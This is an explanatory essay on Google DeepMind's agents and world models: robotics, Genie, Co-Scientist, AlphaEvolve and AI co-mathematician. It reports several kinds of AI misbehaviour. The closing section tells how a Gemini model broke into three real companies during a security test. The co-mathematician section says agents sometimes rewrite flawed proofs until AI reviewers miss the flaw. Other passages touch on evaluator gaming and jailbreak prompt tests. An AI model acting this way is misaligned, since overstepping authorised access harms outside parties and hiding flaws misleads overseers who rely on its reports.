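Google DeepMind develops its robot models as a separate family, Gemini Robotics. Parada (2025), who leads the robotics work, introduced version 1.5 in September with the words "We're powering an era of physical agents". *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) extended the work in July to robot control "from feet to fingertips". *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the newest model on 10 November.

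These systems divide the work much as Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 did. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, an "embodied reasoning" model uses the instruction and the camera video to plan what to do, and a second model turns the plan into movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists "tool orchestration" among the main improvements in the reasoning model released in July. Here "tool" has the narrower sense that engineers give it, meaning something the robot uses.

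The robots have needed more specific training than the word "general" might suggest. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2 on every task in its demonstration video, using human operators, example videos and simulations, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. The laboratory described the release as a milestone towards "physical AGI", its term for a robot that can do anything a person can. XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów* reports that the robots had a 92% success rate at jobs such as unscrewing a light bulb but still had trouble tying a rubbish bag. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at the laboratory, said that the robots had to pause to think about their next movement. They also learn far less efficiently than people, who can adjust after a single mistake.

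The company piloted version 2.5 on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, taking metal brackets from bins and arranging them on trays in the order each car needed. Google DeepMind reports a 96% success rate. If that figure refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a tray of ten correctly on the first try only about two times in three, though it could apparently correct some of its mistakes. Rao told Ars Technica that the last 4% would be difficult.

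As with SIMA 2, a Gemini model helps to produce the robots' practice. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) says that Gemini 4 Argon generates thousands of simulated trials from one scene filmed with real cameras, and helps researchers to work out from video why a task failed. Improvements are then tested on physical robots as well as in simulation. The robot also has less to interpret when handling the brackets than an agent does in a game, because the car on the line determines which part comes next and the robot chooses only how to pick it up.

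Another of Argon's jobs in the factory system is to supervise the robot's decisions and refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind tests this with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of unsafe orders worded to seem harmless. Infobae reports that Argon scored 99.5%, against 82% for the earlier reasoning model, but UA.News reports 98.8% and 73.5%. Both sets of figures come from the company. If they measure the share of orders that the system resists, between 8 and 18 of the 1,500 prompts reported by UA.News would still succeed.

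Unlike a drill, which can't refuse its owner, Apollo 2 is supposed to refuse an order that would hurt somebody. Human direction of a robot like this therefore can't mean that it does whatever the nearest person says. Argon has to judge which orders would hurt somebody, even when the person giving one insists that it is safe.

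## Genie: generated worlds for training agents

SIMA 2 did some of its practice in worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, rather than programmed by people. Genie 3 produced these worlds as video that responded to the agent's movements. Genie is a family of world models that has gone through four versions since February 2024. Each version predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the latest action.

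Google DeepMind's researchers have mostly explained Genie as a way of making agents. Genie itself, though, seems to fit the word "tool" better than Spark or SIMA does, because it doesn't run errands or play games.

### How the first Genie learned what a button does

To learn how actions change an environment, a model normally needs recordings that list the actions. A video of someone playing a platform game shows the character jumping, but it doesn't show which button the player pressed. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, found a way to learn from the video alone. They trained their model on 30,000 hours of online footage from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games. It has three parts:

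1. The video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of codes, choosing each code from a set of 1,024.
2. The latent action model infers what the player did. Its encoder looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and sums up the change with one of only eight codes. Its decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that one code.
3. The dynamics model takes the compressed frames and the action code and predicts the next frame. It has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters.

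Suppose two clips show a character standing at the edge of a gap. In one clip the character jumps, and in the other it steps back. The earlier frames look the same, so the decoder can reconstruct both endings only if the encoder gives them different codes. Over millions of clips, this makes each code stand for a consistent kind of movement, even though nobody has labelled the codes "jump" or "left".

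A player starts the finished model with a picture, such as a photograph or a child's drawing, and then picks a number from 0 to 7 for each new frame. The player has to find out by trial what each number does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. They found that each number had the same effect from one picture to the next.

They also measured whether the buttons made any difference:

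$$\Delta_t\mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}_t) - \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}'_t)$$

PSNR is a standard measure of how closely two images match. Here $x_t$ is the real frame, $\hat{x}_t$ is the frame Genie generates from the inferred actions, and $\hat{x}'_t$ is the one from random actions. If the actions had no effect, both generated frames would match the real one about equally well and the score would be near zero. A version of Genie scored 1.91 on platform games when its latent action model used the original pixels, and 1.33 when it used compressed frames. The compression may have lost some of the movement.

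Inferring actions introduces errors. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes a re-implementation of Genie with a variant that uses an agent's recorded actions instead of inferring them. But most online video has no recorded actions, so the variant can't use it.

Bruce and colleagues hoped that Genie would one day train general agents, and they ran one test toward this goal. They took videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen, and used Genie's latent action model to label every move. They then trained an agent to predict the expert's next label. With as few as 200 examples of real actions to match the labels to the game's controls, the agent did as well as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions. Genie's role in this test was to infer actions from video, and no agent trained inside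 a generated world.

### From 16 frames to two minutes

Genie 2, announced in December 2024, made the worlds three-dimensional and let people move through them with a keyboard and mouse (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024, *Genie 2*). Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, presented it as the first in the series to respond in real time. In January 2026 Google let its top-tier American subscribers try it through a web app, which *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) described as an experimental prototype. Genie 4 came out on 27 October 2026, for selected testers only. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it can generate sound, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* says users can type changes while a scene is running.

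| Version | Picture and speed | Duration and memory | Other stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | 160 × 90 pixels; generates about 1 frame a second | Remembers 16 frames | Can produce unrealistic futures |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 3D; real time only in a faster version with a poorer picture | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds; can redraw things that have left the view | Early research, with much to improve |
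| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 720p at 24 frames a second | A few minutes; remembers about one minute | Few actions for agents; weak on several agents at once, real places and written text |
| Project Genie (January 2026) | Runs on Genie 3 | 60 seconds | Characters can be slow to respond or hard to control; physics can be wrong |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Real time, with sound | Consistent for up to two minutes | Details drift in longer sessions; errors in sound and written text |

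The first Genie's training videos ran at 10 frames a second, so 16 frames covered 1.6 seconds. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, so one minute of consistency requires 1,440 mutually consistent frames, each with 64 times as many pixels as the first Genie's.

Genie 3 generates each frame from a description of the world, the player's actions and the earlier frames, at about 24 frames per second. If a player looks at a red door, turns towards a river and turns back 50 seconds later, the model has to show a red door in the same wall after generating about 1,200 frames in between. An ordinary video game does this easily because it stores a map of the scene with the door in it, but Genie 3 stores no such map.

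If Genie could look back only one frame, it would have to copy the door from the previous copy each time. If each copy had a 99.9% chance of being correct, the door would survive the full minute in only about 24% of cases, since $0.999^{1440} \approx 0.24$. For the door to survive 90% of the time, the chance of losing it could be no more than about 1 in 13,700 per frame. A longer memory helps because the model can refer back to the original door.

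The Indian Express describes Genie 4's two-minute limit as double that of its predecessor, Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had said that Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, so the comparison is probably with Genie 3's one-minute memory. The gain from Genie 3 to Genie 4 is much smaller than the earlier gain from 16 frames to a minute, at least by this measure.

Genie 3's other limits matter more to an agent in training than to a person exploring its worlds. A person can type an instruction to start rain or add a character, but the agent mostly moves around and can't necessarily cause such events by its own actions. Training a kitchen robot, for example, would require a world where the robot could pour water and bump into the cook. In Genie 3, SIMA 2 mainly practiced finding things, which is roughly what the worlds could support.

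### Entertainment, driving and agents

In Project Genie, subscribers describe a character and a place, check a preview picture, and then walk, drive or fly around for up to a minute. They can also build on other people's worlds and download videos of their own. Google suggests educational uses too. For example, a student might enter a painting of a historical scene and question the people in it, although their answers would not be evidence of what the real people thought. Genie 3's developers also propose using it to visit real places and past eras, but warn that the geography won't be exact.

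Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, uses Genie 3 for a more demanding task, simulating driving. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 February. Waymo (2026) says that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously, and that its driving software has covered billions more in simulation. Companies usually train such simulators only on recordings from their own cars, and those recordings rarely include events such as tornadoes. Genie 3 was trained on a far wider range of video. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements of how far away things are.

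Waymo's engineers can control the simulation by describing a scene in words, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or changing how the car drives. They can, for example, replay a real event in which a car gave way to a truck in a narrow street, but have the car go ahead instead to see whether that would have been safe. Waymo's model generates the parts of the scene that the cameras didn't capture. Older methods reconstruct the scene from recorded images, so they fail when the new route strays too far from the original.

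This makes the simulation more flexible, but it also means the model may have made up the part of the street that determines whether it was safe to go ahead. Waymo shows many examples in its announcement but gives no figures for how often simulated outcomes match real ones. The model is still a tool in the ordinary sense, since the engineers choose the question and judge the answer, but they are using it to test an agent that drives a car.

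Google DeepMind emphasizes training agents more than any of these uses. Bruce and colleagues ended their summary of the first Genie with the hope of training "generalist agents of the future". The Genie 2 announcement, whose named authors include Hassabis, opens under the line "Generating unlimited diverse training environments for future general agents". The Decoder quotes a statement from that launch saying the team had always imagined a model that could generate "an endless curriculum for training embodied AGI". The Genie 3 announcement calls world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents can train in them. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* likewise says that DeepMind has always positioned Genie 2 as a way to train other AI systems.

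The later posts put more emphasis on people. Rivas and colleagues devote most of the Project Genie announcement to making and exploring worlds, but still say the laboratory developed Genie 3 to support its "AGI mission". In its coverage of Genie 4, The Indian Express quotes Google DeepMind calling the ability to understand and simulate the world "a crucial aspect of building AGI", then mentions both training environments for robots and agents and new interactive experiences.

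These are launch announcements, and linking a product to AGI makes it sound more important. They are good evidence of what the laboratory wants Genie for, but they don't show that the plan works. In the Genie 2 trials, a SIMA agent opened a red door and a blue door on request. The Genie 3 trials tested whether its worlds suited "future agent training". Both times an existing agent acted in a generated world, which is much easier than learning something there that it can use elsewhere. SIMA 2's later practice is better evidence that the plan works, because its scores rose in landscapes where it hadn't trained.

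An agent trained in a generated world can also learn that world's mistakes. The Genie 2 team published some outtakes, including one in which a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing. A person may find that mistake funny, but if a generated staircase sometimes let a character walk off the side without falling, an agent practising there could learn to do so to save time. A robot controlled by that agent would then try it on a real staircase.

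### Gemini as a world model

Genie is a separate program that an agent can practise in. Hassabis also wants Google's main model to make this kind of prediction itself. He wrote in his May 2025 post for Google that the company was working to extend Gemini 2.5 Pro into a "world model" that could "make plans and imagine new experiences", as the brain does. He named AlphaGo and Genie 2 among the earlier steps toward this.

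Hassabis was using "world model" more broadly than usual. The term usually covers predicting the results of actions, but his phrase "make plans" also covers choosing between them. Suppose the Lisbon traveller's assistant finds a cheap room that she can't cancel. A world model might predict a 30% chance that her meeting will move and leave her paying for an empty room. To decide that a more expensive, refundable room is better, the assistant also needs to know what she wants and compare the two outcomes.

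This work is meant to lead to the universal assistant, so the world model is part of an agent from the start. The Decoder reports a similar view from the reinforcement-learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver, who want agents to learn by trial and error, using internal simulations to predict outcomes, and to depend less on data from people. Hassabis also sees this as the start of a new era, according to The Decoder.

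In Genie 4, Gemini plans the steps of a scene and checks the frames that Genie generates. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon broke a robot's tasks into steps and Genie simulated them in real time. If a simulated arm knocks over a cup, a planner can look for a better route before a real arm attempts the task. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) connects this arrangement with designs older than large language models, and the agent that Ha and Schmidhuber built in 2018 did have separate parts for predicting and acting.

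### Why a general agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* proves that a general agent must have learned a world model, even if no one tried to build one into it. Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt proved the theorem at Google DeepMind.

The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability of an action leading from one state to another must not change over time.

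The agent receives a goal and picks actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Richens and colleagues require that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

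The proof then shows how to recover the agent's model of its environment by offering it choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know that figure tells the robot to push the door ten times, and gives it a choice of two goals. Before starting, it must commit to the door opening either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The researcher can tell from the robot's action which goal it chose.

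When $r$ is 2, a good agent chooses "more than two", which is nearly certain. When $r$ is 6, it still chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. When $r$ is 7, it switches to "at most seven", which is now more likely, at 62%. The researcher can work out from the switching point alone that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With a hundred pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point. She only needs to know which action the robot would choose for each goal, so she can do this without looking inside it or seeing the door open.

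This example assumes a perfect agent. A weaker one may switch a little too early or too late, and the theorem limits how much that can distort the estimate:

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate must be within about 10 percentage points of the truth for goals up to depth 50, and within about 3 for goals up to depth 500. Even if the agent succeeded only half as often as the best possible one, the estimate at depth 500 would have to be within about 4 points. An agent that can handle very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails at many of them.

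The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door jammed on one push in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 500 would be about 0.2 percentage points, or twice the probability of a jam. The agent could be very competent without having learned that the door ever jams. Similarly, a driving agent that handles common tasks well may have learned nothing about tornadoes, which is a good reason for Waymo to simulate them.

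The theorem also doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of each action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing useful about these probabilities. For example, to open the door now, it only has to rank pushing above pulling.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a model with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment had far fewer states than a web page or a street, and the researchers leave making the method practical for large systems to future work.

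If the method can be made practical, it would let people check what an agent has learned about its surroundings even when its developer keeps the agent's internal workings private. The proof shows only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Two readings of Genie

A system can contain a world model without being an agent, so the converse of the theorem is false. A tide table, for example, predicts when a harbour will flood but has no goals. Parker-Holder and Fruchter make the same point about Genie 3, writing that it "is not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions.

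This supports reading Genie as a tool. The player, engineer or agent using it chooses both the goal and the actions. It generates nothing until someone prompts it, and closing the app ends the world. A very capable predictor of this kind might be safer than a very capable agent. Richens and colleagues mention safety proposals built on "passive oracles", which they describe as essentially world models, and Yoshua Bengio's plan for a non-agentic AI is similar.

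On the other reading, Genie is a large part of an unfinished agent. Richens and colleagues point out that someone with an accurate world model can use it to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. In principle, they only have to set a goal, try out sequences of actions in the model and pick the one with the best outcome.

This is difficult in practice. The first Genie had only eight actions, but at ten frames a second there are $8^{10}$ possible action sequences per second, or just over a billion. A planner needs a way to select the few worth trying and a way to evaluate each result. Google already has candidates for both jobs. SIMA 2 chooses actions, one Gemini model graded its attempts, and another plans the steps of Genie 4's scenes.

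I think the first reading is right about Genie and the second is right about what Google DeepMind wants it for.

A flight simulator is a tool by any ordinary standard, and airlines buy them to train pilots. Hassabis's claim about purpose fits Genie well, since people can use it to teach, entertain or test a car. But we can learn little from his claim about the agents that train in Genie, which may later work in places that can't be closed like an app.

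The claim that AGI is a tool would be easy to defend if AGI were a larger Genie that only predicted the results of other people's actions. But Hassabis plans for Gemini to predict, plan and act, all in the same model. The Lisbon traveller could still ask it only what would happen if she booked the cheap room, and then make the booking herself. She would be choosing to use an agent as a tool, and she or Google could change that in the settings.

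## AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve: agents built as scientific tools

Hassabis usually has science in mind when he calls AI a tool. AlphaFold fits that description easily because it is a specialised predictor that takes no actions. But Google DeepMind now builds agents for scientists too. The main examples in its essay on AI in research, *Conjecture Machines* (2026), are Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs and "runs unattended". Because these agents are built for science, Hassabis's description should fit them better than it fits other agents.

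### Hypotheses in a tournament

Google introduced AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, in February 2025. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents, all running on Gemini, that divide up the work:

1. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. She can add constraints, such as which experiments her laboratory can do, and attach hundreds of papers.
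2. A Supervisor agent plans the work and assigns jobs to the other agents.
3. The Generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
4. The Reflection agent reviews them as a journal's referee would. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one.
5. The Ranking agent runs a tournament between hypotheses. The Proximity agent groups similar ones, which are more likely to meet.
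6. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the leading hypotheses. Its new versions have to compete too, and the originals stay in the tournament.
7. The Meta-review agent looks for faults that keep recurring and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions for the next round.
8. The scientist gets a ranked list with an overview, and picks what to test.

She can also intervene earlier, by reviewing hypotheses or entering her own in the tournament.

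The tournament uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200, and a Gemini model decides each match. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that hypothesis $A$ beats hypothesis $B$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1400 should therefore beat a newcomer about 76% of the time.

A high rating reflects Gemini's assessment of a hypothesis and doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also asked experts to compare Co-Scientist's proposals with those of three ordinary models on 11 research goals. The experts didn't know which system had written each proposal. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but the experts' preference was slight, since the midpoint of that scale is 2.5.

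Access to the literature made a larger difference. When the researchers showed the Reflection agent ideas that were already published, it rated their novelty 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

### Eight drugs for leukaemia

The researchers also tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory. In one study they asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions. In these tests, three inhibited leukaemia cells and two had little or no effect.

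The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this cancer, even in preclinical work. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. The table gives the concentration at which KIRA6 had half its maximum effect on each type of cell, so a lower number means more sensitive cells.

| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
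| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

A cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. The promising result, an 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6, comes from one cell line out of four. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this gap and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. But harming HL-60 took about five times as much of the drug as harming the non-leukaemia cells, and harming MOLM-13 took nearly ten times as much. A dose high enough to treat either would probably have harmed the non-leukaemia cells first.

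Four of the eight drugs worked to some degree. That is a useful rate for such a short list, but the oncologists had already removed the suggestions they thought weak. Separating their contribution from Co-Scientist's would require testing drugs they had rejected, or drugs picked at random.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes a related criticism, that people can mistake a testable hypothesis for a discovery. It argues that results like these show only that, under expert guidance, the system generated candidates that then received some support in cell experiments. Gottweis and colleagues mostly agree. They call the experiments a viability check and warn that success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in patients. However, they write in one caption that laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which can't be right if half the drugs had little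 effect.

### AlphaEvolve and its scoring function

Co-Scientist uses a language model to judge which ideas are good, while AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses a program that the user normally writes. Suppose an engineer wants to fit computing jobs onto the machines in a data centre. She describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program, perhaps one that puts each job on the first machine with room. She also supplies an evaluator, which replays last month's jobs and measures how much capacity a candidate program leaves idle.

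AlphaEvolve then takes some of the better programs found so far, asks language models to change them, and runs the results through the evaluator. The best become the starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the selection also preserves some variety, since a population of nearly identical programs would leave little to try.

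The engineer's evaluator doesn't measure waiting times, so a program could score well by postponing large, awkward jobs indefinitely, and AlphaEvolve would keep it. Flaws like this are hard to foresee. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and adjusting what the system rewarded. They directed it by working out what they wanted in far more detail than someone who clicks "Start Task" in Chrome.

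Google uses AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of a language model's computing time. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve also helped to design the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google runs Gemini on TPUs, so an agent built from language models is helping to improve the hardware for later models. AlphaEvolve is therefore closer than SIMA 2 to the "recursively self-improving systems" of Hassabis's July essay, although people still choose the problems and decide whether to adopt the results.

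The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) also generates and scores scientific software. This approach suits forecasting because forecasts can be scored against actual outcomes. According to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026), ERA produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that outperformed the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

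The word "tool" fits AlphaEvolve better than it fits a browser agent that frequently prompts its user for approval, even though AlphaEvolve takes thousands of steps that nobody approves. A browser agent's wrong click can spend someone's money, but a bad scheduling program from AlphaEvolve stays in a database until an engineer installs it, and she can first test it on jobs from a different month.

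### A mathematician in the loop

AI co-mathematician needs more conversation with its user. In May 2026, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues presented it in *AI co-mathematician* as a workspace where a mathematician directs a team of Gemini agents. A coordinator agent first asks what she wants to know and drafts goals, which she can have reworded. Work starts only after she formally approves them. The coordinator then gives each goal to a separate group of agents, which may search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents can mark a report as finished only after AI reviewers accept it.

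The mathematician can send instructions at any time, and the agents can also ask her for help. In one example, about the largest sofa that can get round two corners, the agents' search becomes too slow, so the coordinator asks her whether she has an intuition about which possibilities they could safely ignore.

Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, used it to settle an open problem about groups. Mathematicians can describe a finite group by listing some elements and the rules they obey. For example, the five rotations of a pentagon can be described by one element, a fifth of a turn, and the single rule that five of these turns lead back to the start. Without the rule, the group would be infinite. The problem was whether every finite group has a description in which dropping any one rule would make the group infinite.

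Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system started one attempt to prove the claim and another to disprove it. It produced a proof that one of its reviewers marked as wrong. Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the agents wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He thinks "the system works best when the user is familiar with the area".

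In this case, the expert repaired an idea that the AI had generated. A mathematician from another field might have seen the word "incorrect" and discarded the draft.

The system achieved its best-known result without a mathematician's help, when the research organisation Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with definite answers. One of the problem writers recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the problems were meant to be ones a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. For this test, the developers removed the opening conversation, set solving the problem as the goal and allowed 48 hours. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, a record at the time. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model behind it had scored 19% by itself. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, since Epoch limits how much text other systems can generate but didn't limit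 this one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed the record, on a corrected version of the set.

So the 48% measures how well the agents solve problems that people have already formulated, but we can infer very little from it about how well they work with someone like Lackenby. Zheng and colleagues themselves argue that such systems should be judged mainly on work with mathematicians, and they report that some users found this one less effective.

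Zheng and colleagues list "System Autonomy Requires Ceding Control" among the difficulties. Agents that work for hours will meet problems nobody planned for, and the researchers find that current models show far worse judgement in those situations than people do. An agent that can't fix a flawed argument also sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. The researchers call this relatively rare, but when it happens, the mathematician gets an approved document whose mistake is harder to find than it was in the first draft.

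### Agents with less supervision

Newer systems leave people with less to do. Aletheia pairs an agent that writes proofs with another that checks them and sends back the mistakes. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge within the week allowed, which Google DeepMind describes as the best result. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the paper about Aletheia, lists both Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu as authors. The word "autonomous" is at the opposite end of the laboratory's own scale from "tool", though the title doesn't commit either man to a view of AGI.

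In August, researchers extended Co-Scientist to plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers. According to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, people led the work in materials science, shared it with the system in biology, and let the system run by itself in computer science. The materials project took 25 rounds of human feedback to make a layered material similar to the one the researchers wanted, using a method that avoided a hazardous etching step. The researchers had not yet confirmed the material's atomic structure.

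Computer science was the natural place to let the system work alone. Hassabis explained why on a panel with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to a transcript posted by Versolexis. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their results can be verified, whereas a chemist may not know whether a new compound is right.

### Who supplies the hypotheses

In a discussion of AI with Manyika in Daedalus, Hassabis said he expected that human experts would provide the hypotheses for about the next decade. Both men co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper, which presents a system built to provide hypotheses and "act as a collaborator to scientists". By July 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AI agents "conjecture machines".

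The company's essay includes a direct comparison. Gary Peltz, who studies liver disease at Stanford, chose two existing drugs that he thought might treat liver fibrosis, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of his worked in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is an embarrassing result for the idea that hypotheses will come from experts, though five drugs are very few. If two of the five were bound to work and someone had divided them at random, both would have landed in Co-Scientist's three

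$$\binom{3}{2} \Big/ \binom{5}{2} = \frac{3}{10}$$

or 30% of the time.

The other well-known case involves José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first among five. The agents did very well, but Penadés had given them a well-defined question that he already knew had a good answer, and finding such a question is a large part of research.

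I think Hassabis's expectation is already out of date for hypotheses that answer a question somebody has posed, though it still holds for hypotheses that change which questions people ask. His own test for AGI, arriving at general relativity from what people knew in 1910, calls for the second kind, and Co-Scientist has done nothing close to that.

The human share of the work also depends on the system:

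| System | Who chooses the problem | What counts as success | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | The scientist | Standard criteria such as novelty and testability, plus the scientist's own; Gemini applies them | Experts select candidates, and a laboratory tests them |
| AlphaEvolve | The user | A score from an evaluator, usually the user's own | The evaluator; physical designs still need real tests |
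| AI co-mathematician | The mathematician, who approves the goals | A correct proof or useful finding | AI reviewers first, then the mathematician |

People choose the problem in every row, but their work can be brief. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the suggestions. That work required years of training, as it does in mathematics. In a 2026 paper on AI agents in scientific teams, Morris and colleagues discuss a theorist who wrote up a result with Gemini 3 Pro in eight rounds of prompts. They conclude that the process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper without someone able to spot what the drafts left out.

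In *Co-Scientist* (2026), its announcement of the tool's wider release, Google DeepMind makes users responsible for any decisions they base on the tool's output. Google tells users of auto browse much the same, but the policy is fairer for Co-Scientist, because a scientist can read a hypothesis before anything happens and decide not to test it.

Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can write a 20-page proof in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it. An expert who spent three days on each proof could check about 80 in a working year. An agent that took half an hour on each could write 80 in less than two days. Researchers would have to leave most of the proofs unread or let software check them. Software can reliably check proofs written in a formal language, but much of mathematics isn't yet in that form, and researchers still have to test new drugs in living cells.

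Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories. Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to connect Co-Scientist to such equipment so that it could propose a hypothesis, test it and learn from the result without waiting for a person. Alex Davies, who helps lead the company's mathematics work, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide "what questions are worth pursuing next".

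## Gemini's unauthorised entry into three companies, and what the safety plans assume

An agent that can reach other people's computers may do harm before anyone reviews its work, whereas a bad hypothesis from Co-Scientist does nothing until a scientist acts on it. During a security test in May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies that had no part in the test. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

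### The test and who heard about it

Irregular, an independent firm that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities, was running the exercise. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software inside a test environment. Irregular had therefore told it to break in somewhere, but the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model could access the internet. It went online and entered three companies' systems, which it took to be part of the test, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026).

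Google says the model stopped in all three cases after determining that the companies were real. It reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's view that the companies suffered no harm. Neither Google nor Irregular has publicly identified the companies, so outsiders can't ask them whether they were harmed.

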